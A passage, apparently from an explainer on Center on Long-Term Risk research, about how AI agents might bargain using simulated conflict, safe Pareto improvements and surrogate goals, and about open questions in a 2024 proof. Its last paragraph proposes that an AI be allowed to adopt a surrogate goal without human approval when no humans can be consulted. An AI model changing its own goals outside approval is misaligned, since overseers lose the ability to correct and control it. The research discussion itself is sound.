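Making conflict less destructive can change how parties bargain. Suppose the first AI hasn't yet committed itself and demands 70 of 100 units. The second can accept the remaining 30 or fight a real war for an average of 20, so it accepts. If the second can expect 40 from a simulated war, it will refuse the 30. The first AI then averages 60 instead of getting 70, so it has no reason to agree to the simulation.

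It would agree if the second AI bound itself to bargain as though the war would be real. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls one version of this condition participation independence, which means that an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had refused to take part. A stricter version, foreknowledge independence, requires the same demands as if the agent had known about the refusal before deciding what to ask for. For example, an AI that expects its counterpart to take part might demand 60 per cent, and keep to that demand even if the counterpart refuses. If it had expected a refusal, it would have demanded 50 per cent. This AI meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers haven't settled whether the second is necessary.

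Even with such limits, an agent might worry that opponents who don't take part will bargain harder against it because it is willing to use a fallback. The parties might also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would recreate the original problem.

In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each agent would prefer to use the same improvement. It would leave no agent worse off than if it had given in completely to the others' demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers several parts of this result unsettled:

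- The proof assumes that agents commit independently of each other. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument also holds when one commits first, but researchers still need to check this.
- Agents must not expect opponents who refuse the improvement to bargain harder against those who accept it. This may be wrong if opponents respond to the simple fact that an agent uses such improvements.
- Each agent must be able to verify how the other would have responded to different commitments, as well as what it has actually committed to do.
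- One of the published procedures offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. It probably needs an extra condition, but nobody has confirmed that the corrected version works.

Developers could also rule out these methods by accident. Suppose a developer forbids an AI to change its goals without human approval, which is normally a sensible precaution. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal that might limit further damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans. Timing may also matter, because surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before making other bargaining commitments.
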